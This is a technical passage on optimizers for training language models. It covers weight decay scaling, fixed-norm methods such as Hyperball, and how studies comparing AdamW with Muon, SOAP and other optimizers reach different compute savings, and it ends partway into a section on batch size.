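Since $C = 6ND$, the best fraction of each weight to remove per step depends only on batch size and total compute, not on how the developer divides that compute between parameters and tokens. Qiu and colleagues found the same when they varied model size within a fixed compute budget.

Tuning the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ usually brings a small gain. For a 111-million-parameter model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, it lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805, while tuning the learning rate lowered it to 2.808. The gain is larger for very large batches. For a 610-million-parameter model trained with 8,064 sequences per batch, tuning $\lambda$ lowered the loss from 2.923 to 2.891, while tuning the learning rate didn't help.

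### Weight decay and width

Lechao Xiao (2024) found in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* that AdamW scales better when independent weight decay, the fraction of each weight removed per step, is proportional to 1/width. Qiu and colleagues found that the same rule is close to optimal for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo at 20 tokens per parameter. In their models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, halving or doubling the weight decay given by the rule never improved the loss.

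Developers who use μP with AdamW get this scaling with a constant $\lambda$, because μP makes AdamW's hidden-layer learning rate proportional to 1/width, which gives $\eta\lambda \propto 1/d$. Muon's hidden-layer learning rate doesn't change with width, so a constant $\lambda$ removes the same fraction of each weight per step at every width. To get the same scaling with Muon, $\lambda$ has to fall as 1/width. If $\lambda$ is right at width 256 and is left unchanged, it is eight times too high at width 2,048.

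The 1/width rule may not hold for much larger models. Qiu and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, and the number of training tokens for their small models grew roughly in proportion to width, so the rule kept the timescale nearly constant. In large transformers of constant proportions, $N$ grows as $d^3$. At 20 tokens per parameter, keeping the timescale constant requires $\eta\lambda \propto 1/d^3$ if the batch size is fixed, or $1/d^{1.5}$ if it grows as $\sqrt D$.

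Kosson and colleagues found that the learning rate transfers better with a constant $\eta\lambda$. This agrees with a constant timescale, because they trained every width on the same number of tokens. But it is hard to reconcile with the *Power Lines* law, which implies that $\eta\lambda$ should fall as $1/\sqrt N$ when $D$ and $M$ are fixed. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) proposes another criterion for AdamW, which is to choose $\lambda$ so that each sublayer amplifies its input by the same factor at every width.

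### Weight decay as a control on learning speed

Normalization layers cancel much of the effect of a weight matrix's overall size, so the network's output depends mainly on the matrix's direction. An update of a given size changes the direction of a large matrix less than that of a small one.

Suppose that successive updates are uncorrelated and have Frobenius norm $U$. Each step then adds $\eta^2U^2$ to the squared norm of the weights, and weight decay removes a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$. The norm $R$ settles where the two balance:

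$$R = U\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}, \qquad \frac{\eta U}{R} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

The second quantity is the angle, in radians, by which the weights turn at each step. Momentum makes successive updates similar, which changes the constants but not the dependence on $\eta$ and $\lambda$. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) checked this with two AdamW runs with the same $\eta\lambda$. One used a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2, and the other used 0.004 and 0.1. The loss curves nearly coincided, although the attention weights tracked were about twice as large in the second run.

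Because $R$ depends on $\eta/\lambda$, the weights shrink late in training as the learning rate falls. Scaled weight decay prevents this by multiplying $\lambda$ by $\eta_t/\eta_{\max}$, so that $\eta/\lambda$ stays constant after warmup. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* tested the method with Muon on mixture-of-experts models of 72 to 932 million parameters, trained on about 600 tokens per active parameter. With scaled decay, the largest model matched the best loss of constant decay in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, about 30% fewer. However, both methods used the same learning rate and $\lambda$.

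Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, repeated the comparison on much smaller models and tuned each method separately. The models had 1.9 to 15 million active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. With shared settings, scaled decay lowered the smallest model's loss by 0.035 bits per byte, equivalent to a 1.52× saving in compute. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both methods, the gap shrank to 0.0026 bits per byte, a saving of only 1.03×. The shared weight decay had been too strong for both methods, but it hurt constant decay more because constant decay stays strong until the end of training. The best $\eta\lambda$ was about a fifth of the shared value with constant decay and about a quarter with scaled decay.

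The same problem probably inflated the 30% saving. With a peak learning rate of 0.0048 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the memory of the 932-million-parameter model was about 2,100 steps, or 0.6% of the run. The *Power Lines* law gives an optimal memory of 4% of the run at 600 tokens per parameter. The comparison is rough because that law describes AdamW, but it suggests that the constant decay was several times too strong.

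The small advantage that remained after tuning grew with model size. In sweeps of weight decay alone, it rose from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte between the smallest and largest models, while the advantage with shared settings fell from 0.035 to 0.024. Scaled decay did better in all four pairs of runs at the smallest size, so the advantage there is probably real. The growth is less certain because it was measured at only three model sizes, with one random seed at each of the larger two, and some of the best weight decays lay outside the range that Xin tested. Extrapolating the best settings from the two smaller sizes to the largest also raised the loss by up to 0.002 bits per byte, almost half the advantage that Xin was trying to measure.

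### Fixing the size of the weights

Instead of adjusting weight decay, an optimizer can hold the size of each weight matrix constant. Hyperball, the method that Wen, Dang and colleagues proposed, does this for the attention and feed-forward matrices:

$$W \leftarrow R\,\frac{\widetilde W}{\|\widetilde W\|_F}, \qquad \widetilde W = W - \eta R\,\frac{U}{\|U\|_F}.$$

Here $U$ is the update matrix from any base optimizer, such as Adam or Muon, and $R$ is the initial Frobenius norm of the weights. Each step turns the weights by an angle of roughly $\eta$, and rescaling restores their norm to $R$. Weight decay is unnecessary because the rescaling would undo almost all of its effect.

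Wen, Dang and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the Chinchilla number of tokens. At the largest size, AdamW would need 20% to 30% more tokens to match Muon with Hyperball (MuonH), and about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. An 8-billion-parameter MuonH model trained on 159 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW model's, but the researchers chose the settings for both by hand. On a public benchmark that measures the number of steps needed to reach a loss of about 3.28, Hyperball reduced Adam's count from 5,625 to 4,875. MuonH needed 3,325 steps, the same number as a tuned Muon with weight decay.

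The best learning rate varied little between models, as one might expect given that $\eta$ directly sets the angle per step. In runs of 10 billion tokens, it varied by at most a factor of 1.4 across widths of 128 to 2,048 and depths of 4 to 512 layers, compared with a factor of two to four for AdamW and Muon with weight decay.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) disputes the result for depth. In a residual network, the layers' changes add up, so turning every layer by a fixed angle changes the output of a deeper network more. The paper proposes HyperP, a set of rules for MuonH that multiplies the output of each residual block by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, and scales the learning rate as

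$$\eta \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt L\,D^{0.32}}.$$

The exponent for $D$ comes from a 208-million-parameter model trained on 10 to 166 billion tokens, and it equals the one Bjorck and colleagues measured for AdamW.

| Change | Hyperball tests | HyperP tests |
|---|---|---|
| Width | best rate nearly constant at 4 layers | no correction needed, but tested only together with depth |
| Depth | best rate nearly constant at width 128 | best rate halved from 8 to 24 layers without the depth rule |
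| Training tokens | no transfer test | best rate fell as $D^{-0.32}$ |

So the same learning rate carried over across widths, but not across training lengths. The conflicting results for depth may come from differences in architecture. The Hyperball tests varied depth in very narrow networks with a different arrangement of normalization layers, whereas the HyperP tests increased width and depth together, as developers usually do.

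With the HyperP rules, a base learning rate tuned at 8 layers stayed optimal up to 20 layers. At the largest budget, about $6\times10^{21}$ operations for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, Muon with weight decay would have needed 1.58 times as much compute to match MuonH with HyperP. Without these rules, MuonH did worse than ordinary Muon, needing about 1.4 times as much compute for the same loss.

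The figure of 1.58 probably overstates the benefit of fixing the norm. The rules for the Muon baseline did not lower its learning rate for longer training. They also reduced its independent weight decay only threefold, in line with 1/width, while the number of steps grew about 18-fold. The weights' memory of past updates therefore shrank from about 20% of the run to 3%, although tokens per parameter stayed at 50. At the smallest size, where the researchers tuned both methods directly, their losses were almost equal (2.475 for MuonH and 2.479 for Muon).

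Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, tested whether Hyperball's benefit comes mainly from its effect on the learning rate. With ordinary weight decay, the weights grow early in training, so each Muon step turns them by a smaller angle even at a constant learning rate. With MuonH, the angle stays proportional to the learning rate. They recorded the angle at each step of a MuonH run and adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate to match it, then did the reverse, matching MuonH to ordinary Muon. In both cases, changing the learning rate alone largely reproduced the other optimizer's loss curve, including MuonH's slow start and later lead. Lowering MuonH's learning rate faster improved its early progress but could leave it behind ordinary Muon by the end.

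## What controlled comparisons of optimizers found

Four studies from 2025 compared AdamW with newer optimizers by training language models with each. Their estimates of how much compute AdamW needs to match Muon range from 1.1 to 2 times Muon's, and one study ranked two less familiar optimizers above Muon. Most of the disagreement comes from how well each team tuned AdamW and how it chose settings for models too large to tune fully.

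### The compute multiplier

Researchers convert a gap in loss into a compute multiplier, or speedup, because the gap alone doesn't show how much compute an optimizer saves. The multiplier is the compute AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the other optimizer needs to reach it.

Wen and colleagues do this for one model size at a time. They train AdamW on several amounts of data, fit a power law with a floor to the final losses, and solve for the amount of data at which AdamW would match the other optimizer. For example, their AdamW models with 520 million parameters ended at losses of 3.110, 3.023, 2.958 and 2.913 after 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla amount of data. If $x$ is that multiple, a least-squares fit gives

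$$L_{\text{AdamW}}(x) \approx 2.791 + 0.319\,x^{-0.464}.$$

Muon reached 3.073 at $x = 1$. AdamW would reach the same loss at

$$x = \left(\frac{0.319}{3.073-2.791}\right)^{1/0.464} \approx 1.3,$$

so Muon's multiplier is about 1.3.

Qiu and colleagues compare the optimizers' compute using a series of models that all train on 20 tokens per parameter, and interpolate between AdamW's results on log-log axes. At 190 million parameters, AdamW's loss was 3.236 and Muon's was 3.178. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, AdamW would need about 1.4 times the compute to close that 1.8% gap.

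Near the compute-optimal ratio, the two definitions give almost the same result, because extra parameters and extra tokens are equally useful there. They diverge in long runs, where extra tokens reduce the loss so little that closing even a tiny gap takes many of them. On the AdamW curve for Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter models, closing a gap of 0.004 nats takes 3.5% more tokens at the Chinchilla ratio and 10% more at eight times that ratio.

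### Tokens, operations and hours

Wen and colleagues measure savings in tokens, and Qiu and colleagues measure them in forward- and backward-pass operations, so neither measure includes the optimizer's own computation. Developers pay for training time, however, and if the optimizer makes each step longer by a fraction $o$, a token saving of $s$ times becomes a time saving of $s/(1+o)$ times. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that kept the overhead of matrix-preconditioned optimizers below 10%. At 10%, a token saving of 1.4 times becomes a time saving of 1.27 times, and a token saving of 1.1 times saves no time.

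The overhead also depends on the batch size. By the formula for Newton-Schulz iterations, Muon's arithmetic adds at most 0.7% in Wen and colleagues' largest models, which used batches of about a million tokens. It adds up to 6% in Qiu and colleagues' largest models, because their batches were only 131,000 tokens. Counting this overhead would lower Qiu and colleagues' saving from 1.4 times to about 1.3 times.

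In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) timed 100 steps of each optimizer on a single GPU, with models of 30 million to 1 billion parameters. Most optimizers took nearly the same time. Only SOAP was clearly slower, and the gap grew with model size. The test used batches of 16 sequences, which make the optimizer's share of each step larger than it would be in a real run, so it probably overstates how much SOAP slows training.

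### Savings from 1.1 to 2 times

*Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu et al., Moonshot AI, February 2025), released with the Moonlight model, gives the highest estimate of Muon's compute savings. It compared Muon with AdamW on models of about 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio and found that Muon needed roughly half the compute at every size.

In September 2025, Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on Llama-style models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics and measured the loss on C4, a separate web dataset. To tune each optimizer, they started from settings close to those its developers used, varied one setting at a time over a grid, and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats. They cycled through the settings until nothing improved. This procedure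 can miss a better combination that requires changing two settings together, such as learning rate and weight decay, but they tuned AdamW as thoroughly as the other optimizers.

Applying the calculation above to all their Muon runs gives these multipliers:

| Model size | 1× Chinchilla | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| 300 million | 1.29 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
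| 520 million | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| 1.2 billion | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

The values for long runs are less certain. A change of 0.003 nats in Muon's loss, about the difference between identical runs, moves the values for 1× Chinchilla by 1% to 3% and those for 8× by 4% to 7%.

No optimizer achieved a speedup of more than about 1.4 times over AdamW. The four matrix-preconditioned optimizers (Muon, SOAP, Scion and Kron, which adjusts its preconditioning matrices in small steps instead of computing inverse roots) nearly always beat those that scale each gradient entry separately. The best of the entry-by-entry optimizers were AdamW variants designed to make the momentum less noisy or more up to date. One of them, NAdamW, gives the newest gradient extra weight in the momentum. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, it reached a loss of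 2.749, compared with 2.748 for Muon and 2.752 for AdamW. AdamW had the highest loss of the three but also the highest average score across ten benchmarks, at 67.2%, compared with 67.0% for Muon and 66.7% for NAdamW.

Wen and colleagues also conclude that SOAP overtakes Muon when models train on at least eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, but the evidence for this is weak. In the 8× and 16× runs with up to 520 million parameters, SOAP never beat the best Muon run by more than 0.002 nats, which is less than the variation between identical runs. The losses support only the conclusion that SOAP trails Muon at the Chinchilla ratio and catches up with more data.

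Qiu and colleagues (December 2025) used the same model widths and depths as Wen and colleagues, but different training text and a different vocabulary. They tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo thoroughly only at 190 million parameters. For larger models, they scaled the learning rate by μP and made independent weight decay proportional to 1/width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, the three matrix-preconditioned optimizers, were each close to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters, with no clear decline as the models grew.

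Semenov and colleagues reported final losses and rankings instead of multipliers. They trained about 2,900 models on web text, the largest of which was a standard transformer with 720 million parameters. AdEMAMix and MARS, two modified versions of AdamW, ranked highest at that size.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | AdamW's peak learning rate | Result for Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
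| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | about 20 | 0.0008 to 0.0009 | 2× |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.13 to 1.2 billion | 20 to 160, some 320 | 0.008 down to 0.002 | 1.4× falling to 1.1× |
| Semenov and colleagues | 0.12 to 0.72 billion | 8 to 270 | 0.001 to 0.002 at the larger sizes | behind AdEMAMix and MARS |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | 20 | 0.004 down to 0.0013 in hidden layers | steady 1.4× |

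The learning rates differ by up to a factor of ten, far more than the differences in model size can justify.

### How a weak baseline inflates a saving

Many papers on new optimizers copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues doubled the training speed of this recipe by changing only the learning rate. Their sweep for a 130-million-parameter model makes the doubling plausible. AdamW's loss was 3.550 at a learning rate of 0.004, 3.529 at 0.008 and 3.538 at 0.016, and the run at 0.032 failed. A parabola through the three successful runs suggests that using 0.0006 would raise the loss by about 0.23 nats, which would take 2.4 times as many tokens to offset. This estimate extrapolates far below the learning rates in those runs, but an optimizer that only matched a well-tuned AdamW could clearly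 have looked twice as fast as this baseline.

Several claims of twofold savings come from comparisons with a baseline of this kind, including those for MARS, FOCUS and Cautious AdamW, which skips updates whose sign disagrees with the latest gradient. The first version of the MARS paper itself reported that AdamW performed much better with a learning rate of 0.003.

Sophia is an optimizer that estimates the curvature for each weight. Its developers tuned AdamW's learning rate when comparing the two, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, so the text each machine processed was correlated. This made high learning rates unstable and lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With full shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant saving from Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

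Wen and colleagues make a similar criticism of Liu and colleagues, who used unusually low AdamW learning rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009. Liu and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's so that both optimizers could share a learning rate. According to Wen and colleagues, this sharing works best at low rates, while AdamW alone does better at higher ones.

This could explain much of the twofold saving at 520 million parameters, but less of it at 1.2 billion. At 520 million, Wen and colleagues generally found the best learning rates between 0.004 and 0.008, so Liu and colleagues' value would be at least about five times too low. If the 130-million-parameter sweep is a fair guide, a fivefold error makes AdamW need about 1.5 times the tokens. Multiplied by a true saving of 1.3, that gives an apparent saving of roughly 2. At 1.2 billion, AdamW's chosen learning rate was 0.002,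 so Liu and colleagues' value would be too low by a factor of about 2.4, which would turn a true saving of 1.2 into an apparent saving of only about 1.4. Differences in batch size and data could shift these figures, since both affect the best learning rate.

Wen and colleagues also cite a study in which the company Essential AI found that AdamW needs 1.1 to 1.2 times as many tokens as Muon.

Giving all optimizers the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair either. The best weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ was about 0.6 for Lion but 0.1 for AdamW, probably because Lion moves every weight by the full learning rate $\eta$, whereas AdamW typically moves them by about a fifth of that. Lion therefore needs a lower $\eta$, and a higher $\lambda$ to keep $\eta\lambda$, the fraction of each weight that decay removes per step, about the same. Kron needed a $\lambda$ of about 0.5, and would have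 lost its advantage over AdamW with the customary 0.1.

A twofold error in the learning rate can be enough to change how optimizers rank. At 520 million parameters and 8× Chinchilla, SOAP reached a loss of 2.899 with a learning rate of 0.004, and MARS reached 2.906. When Wen and colleagues doubled SOAP's learning rate, its loss rose to 2.906, the same as MARS's.

Comparing optimizers before training finishes also distorts the results. Loss curves can cross several times while the learning rate decays, because a setting that speeds up early progress may leave the model on a plateau later. Gaps between optimizers also tend to be larger early in training than at the end. Liu and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models at checkpoints where the learning rate had not fully decayed, which Wen and colleagues think may have favored Muon considerably. The experiments on SPlus, another optimizer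 with a claimed twofold saving, held the learning rate constant throughout.

The learning-rate schedule also affects the comparison. In Semenov and colleagues' tests, Muon usually did best with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, while AdamW and most other optimizers did better with cosine decay. The difference between schedules was generally below 5% of compute, but 5% is about half of what a 1.1× speedup saves.

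Public speed contests give entrants less reason to tune the baseline than to set a new record. Wen and colleagues report that Muon's speedup over AdamW was 1.3 times in the original NanoGPT speedrun, a race to train a small model to a fixed loss. Such figures depend on the baseline. In the later Hyperball study, ordinary Adam needed 1.7 times as many steps as a tuned Muon, but Adam with fixed weight norms needed only 1.5 times as many. Semenov and colleagues add that methods that win short races may not be the best in long runs. In their smallest models, many optimizers beat AdamW after 1 or 2 billion tokens, but AdamW later caught up with several of them.

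### AdEMAMix and MARS against Muon

AdEMAMix adds a second momentum to AdamW's usual one. The second momentum averages gradients over thousands of steps, so old gradients can still contribute to the update while the usual momentum responds to recent ones. MARS adds a multiple of the gradient's change since the previous step to the gradient before AdamW processes it. The multiple is a tunable strength times the ratio $\beta_1/(1-\beta_1)$, and the ratio is 9 at $\beta_1 = 0.9$. The added term offsets the momentum's lag and is meant to reduce the variance of the update.

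Semenov and colleagues trained 720-million-parameter models with batches of about 1 million tokens for 8,000, 16,000 and 48,000 steps, or 11 to 68 tokens per parameter. AdEMAMix had the lowest losses and MARS the second lowest, both well ahead of the rest. SOAP beat AdamW in the shorter runs but fell behind it in the longest. MARS did less well in the 520-million-parameter runs of Wen and colleagues, who did not test AdEMAMix. Its speedup over AdamW was only about 1.06× at the Chinchilla ratio and 1.13× at eight times that ratio, while Muon's was 1.3× at both.

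Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the small batches in Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments. Batch size can't fully explain it, because Semenov and colleagues' 720-million-parameter runs used batches as large as those of Wen and colleagues. Learning rates are another likely cause. Semenov and colleagues reused many settings from smaller models, and for some optimizers they did not retune the learning rate at the larger size. Their learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 are well below the 0.004 to 0.008 that Wen and colleagues found best at 520 million parameters.

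Semenov and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.002 on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 16.8 billion tokens. SOAP and Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate tested, so their optimal rates may be higher still. MARS's results varied little with the learning rate. In their Muon runs, Wen and colleagues also tuned a separate learning rate for the embeddings, which lowered the loss further.

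In the comparison by Semenov and colleagues, Muon's ranking also depended on which version was tested. The original version applies no weight decay to the matrices it updates. The version from Liu and colleagues does, and it performed far better at all three model sizes. Testing only the original would make Muon look like a poor optimizer.

The other result concerns SOAP. Semenov and colleagues trained a 583-million-parameter model on 13 billion tokens in batches of 2 million tokens, close to one of the experiments in the paper that introduced SOAP. The popular training software used for that paper decays the learning rate only to a tenth of its peak, uses very little weight decay and penalizes large output scores. When Semenov and colleagues lowered the final learning rate to a hundredth of the peak, raised weight decay to 0.1 and dropped the penalty, AdamW beat SOAP. Wen and colleagues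 and Qiu and colleagues both found SOAP ahead after tuning it separately, so this reversal shows only that AdamW gained more from the new settings, not that AdamW is better.

AdEMAMix's lead is better supported than MARS's. It held across three sizes of standard transformer and most training lengths, and no other study here contradicts it. But it depended on tuning. For runs of 16.8 billion tokens or more, Semenov and colleagues lengthened AdEMAMix's slow average from about 1,000 to 10,000 steps, and without that change SOAP nearly caught up. SOAP overtook AdEMAMix in the longest mixture-of-experts run, where they had reused the settings from a standard transformer.

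### Whether the saving shrinks as models grow

Qiu and colleagues suspect that savings shrink in other studies because the hyperparameters of the larger models are wrong. They tested this by deliberately scaling their own models' hyperparameters incorrectly. The savings quickly disappeared when they left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged as width grew. When they instead scaled both settings for Muon as 1/width, which suits AdamW, its saving fell below 1.1 times at 1.4 billion parameters. Correcting only one of the two settings did not keep the saving constant.

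So wrong scaling can produce the decline that Wen and colleagues saw, but that doesn't prove it did. Wen and colleagues did not leave their settings unchanged. They tuned 12 combinations of model size and data for each optimizer, up to 520 million parameters, and fitted a formula to every setting whose best value moved:

$$h(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A}D^{-B} + \beta.$$

They then used the formula, rounded to their grid, for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

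Part of the decline already appears in the 12 tuned combinations. At the Chinchilla ratio, Muon's multiplier fell from 1.41 at 130 million parameters to about 1.3 at 300 and 520 million. Wen and colleagues tuned every setting directly at all three sizes, so faulty extrapolation can't have caused this drop, which is also larger than the variation between identical runs.

The further drop to between 1.10 and 1.18 at 1.2 billion parameters is less certain, because Wen and colleagues checked the fitted settings thoroughly in only one case. For AdamW at 1× Chinchilla, they ran 20 configurations and found that the fitted settings came within 0.003 nats of the best loss. They trained AdamW once at each longer duration, and SOAP and NAdamW once at every duration. For Muon, they tried two learning rates at 1×, 2× and 4×, and one at 8×.

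For AdamW at this size, 0.003 nats is equivalent to about 3% of the tokens at 1× and 7% at 8×. An error of 0.003 nats is therefore minor in the run that Wen and colleagues checked, but it would be large relative to a 1.1× saving in the runs they did not check.

SOAP's results show that the formula could fail badly. At 1× Chinchilla, SOAP ended at a loss of 2.940, well above AdamW's 2.905 and equivalent to a multiplier of 0.76, but at the longer durations it saved 7% to 9%. The jump between 1× and 2× looks more like a bad setting or an unstable run than a property of the optimizer. Wen and colleagues also stored SOAP's momentum in 16-bit numbers at this size to save memory, which they say may have lowered its performance slightly.

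For Muon, the learning rate is a concern in the longest run. Doubling it from 0.004 to 0.008 changed the losses as follows:

| Data | Loss at 0.004 | Loss at 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× Chinchilla | 2.891 | 2.886 |
| 2× | 2.827 | 2.833 |
| 4× | 2.780 | 2.793 |
| 8× | 2.748 | not tested |

The best learning rate falls as training gets longer, so the 8× run might have done better below 0.004. Lowering its loss by only 0.003 nats would raise Muon's multiplier from 1.10 to 1.19. A lower learning rate did help in the 16× runs at 130 million parameters, where halving it from 0.008 to 0.004 reduced Muon's loss from 3.202 to 3.192 and erased almost all of SOAP's lead.

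Weight decay is probably the bigger problem. Wen and colleagues treated Muon's $\lambda$ as independent of scale and kept it at 0.1. They counted a setting as independent if one value came within 0.0064 nats of the best loss in each of six tuned combinations, none larger than 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, a difference of 0.0064 nats is equivalent to 6% of the tokens at 1× and 17% at 8×.

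They did retune AdamW's $\lambda$. At 1× Chinchilla, its learning rate fell from 0.008 at the smallest size to 0.002 at the largest, and its $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 0.2, so the fraction of each weight removed per step halved. Under Qiu and colleagues' rule, that fraction would fall to a third over this range of widths, from 512 to 1,536. Keeping $\lambda$ at 0.1 would have raised AdamW's loss by 0.011 nats, roughly the effect of training on 10% fewer tokens. Muon's best run at 1.2 billion parameters removed twice as much of each weight per step as AdamW's.

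In Qiu and colleagues' smallest model, halving Muon's best weight decay raised the loss by 0.005 nats. If this increase grows with the square of the logarithm of the error, a weight decay that is off by a factor of three would raise the loss by about 0.013 nats. Subtracting that from Muon's loss at 1.2 billion parameters and 1× Chinchilla would raise its multiplier from 1.18 to about 1.33, close to the values at 300 and 520 million parameters. This rough estimate assumes that 0.1 was the right weight decay for the smallest models and that setting it too high raises the loss as much as setting it too low by the same factor.

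At 8× Chinchilla, both optimizers may have had too much weight decay. AdamW and Muon each removed 0.04% of a weight per step at the peak learning rate, so the weights averaged updates over about 2,500 steps, or 1.4% of the run. Under the *Power Lines* law, which describes AdamW, the best averaging period is about 8% of the run. The multiplier of 1.10 therefore comes from comparing two runs that were probably both suboptimal.

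Qiu and colleagues checked their larger models more evenly, testing halved and doubled settings for all four optimizers. These tests suggested that better tuning could lower loss by at most 0.1%, equivalent to about 2% of compute, so tuning errors are unlikely to account for a 1.4-fold saving. However, the result covers only training at 20 tokens per parameter, and every model used the same small batch size, far below what developers use for large models.

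Their data also contain a hint of a decline. In a separate experiment, they fixed the compute budget and looked for the best model size for each optimizer. Muon did best with larger models and fewer tokens than AdamW, averaging about 7.4 tokens per parameter compared with 9.6.

| Compute budget | AdamW's best loss | Muon's best loss | Approximate multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the 190-million-parameter run | 3.226 | 3.157 | 1.5 |
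| Equal to the 380-million-parameter run | 2.996 | 2.943 | 1.45 |
| Equal to the 640-million-parameter run | 2.850 | 2.806 | 1.4 |

The trend is uncertain because the multipliers come from interpolating between AdamW's losses, and the last one from extrapolating beyond them. However, a slow decline is compatible with both studies, unlike a drop to 1.1 times at about 1 billion parameters.

Wen and colleagues also fitted a separate Chinchilla law to each optimizer's results and predicted that AdamW would slightly outperform Muon at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio. Their constants give a loss of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. This gap of 0.002 nats is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon), and any tuning errors at 1.2 billion parameters would also affect the fits. The prediction is therefore weak evidence that Muon's advantage would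 disappear at that size.

For models of about 1 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio, the evidence best supports a saving by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. Liu and colleagues' factor of 2 depends on an AdamW learning rate that was probably too low, and the factor of 1.1 comes mainly from long runs in which the settings of both optimizers are in doubt.

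## How batch size changes which optimizer is best

Most of these comparisons tested each optimizer at a single batch size for a given model and amount of data. Batch size determines how noisy each gradient is and, for a fixed number of tokens, how many steps the optimizer takes. Optimizers respond differently to both, so a ranking from one batch size may not hold at another.

### Muon and AdamW at large batches

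Shah, Polloreno and colleagues at Essential AI trained 500-million-parameter models with 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025). They used 8 chips for the smallest batches and 128 for the largest, as a developer might to finish sooner. On both web text and Python code, Muon reached a given loss with combinations of chip count and training time that AdamW could not match.

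Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW. In models with 1 billion parameters, this saving stayed the same or grew as batches got larger. We can relate this to the critical batch size with the earlier formula $D = D_{\min} + K_{\min}M$, which gives

$$\frac{D^{\text{AdamW}}}{D^{\text{Muon}}} = \frac{D_{\min}^{\text{AdamW}} + K_{\min}^{\text{AdamW}}M}{D_{\min}^{\text{Muon}} + K_{\min}^{\text{Muon}}M}.$$

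The ratio between AdamW's and Muon's token requirements is the ratio of their minimum tokens for small batches and the ratio of their minimum steps for very large ones. If these two ratios are equal, both optimizers have the same critical batch size, yet Muon saves the same share of tokens at every batch size. A developer therefore can't tell from the critical batch size alone which optimizer is better for large batches. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests on web text, both optimizers could use batches of up to 3.5 million tokens without needing extra data. Beyond that point, AdamW's token requirement rose much faster than Muon's.

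It is less certain that the saving grows with batch size than that it exists. Shah and colleagues tuned most finely on a 100-million-parameter model and ran only a smaller sweep across batch sizes at 1 billion parameters. They also used each run to measure several target losses, so the models reached most of the targets before the learning rate had finished decaying, when gaps between optimizers tend to be larger.

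### Simpler optimizers at very small batches

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) compared Muon, Adam, Adafactor and gradient descent without momentum at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences, or about 500 to 2.1 million tokens. They trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens and tuned the learning rate and the decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ together for each batch size. All four optimizers did best with the smallest batches, where their final losses were similar. As batches grew, every optimizer got worse and the gaps between them widened.

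Adam did well at small batch sizes only with a higher $\beta_2$. Marek and colleagues keep the half-life of the second moment constant in tokens, so when the batch size changes from $M$ to $M'$, the new value is $\beta_2^{M'/M}$. A $\beta_2$ of 0.95 at 512 sequences becomes 0.9999 at one sequence. When they repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 sequences had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, the small batches caught up with the adjusted $\beta_2$. The best learning rate rose only about threefold between 1 and 1,024 sequences, instead of the 32-fold implied by the square-root rule.

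The evidence from larger models is mixed. At 1.3 billion parameters, plain gradient descent with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512 per batch, but AdamW's settings were copied from GPT-3 and not retuned. At 124 million parameters, where Marek and colleagues tuned every optimizer's learning rate, gradient descent was slightly worse than AdamW.

Few developers of large models could use very small batches, because each chip needs at least several hundred tokens per step to run efficiently and a large cluster therefore needs millions. Muon would also need much more computation per token at these batch sizes. By the earlier formula for Newton-Schulz iterations, orthogonalization could take up to five times as much arithmetic as the forward and backward passes at width 2,048 and 2,048 tokens per batch. A simpler optimizer can therefore be the better choice at very small batches, even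 if its loss is slightly higher.

### Five optimizers retuned at every batch size

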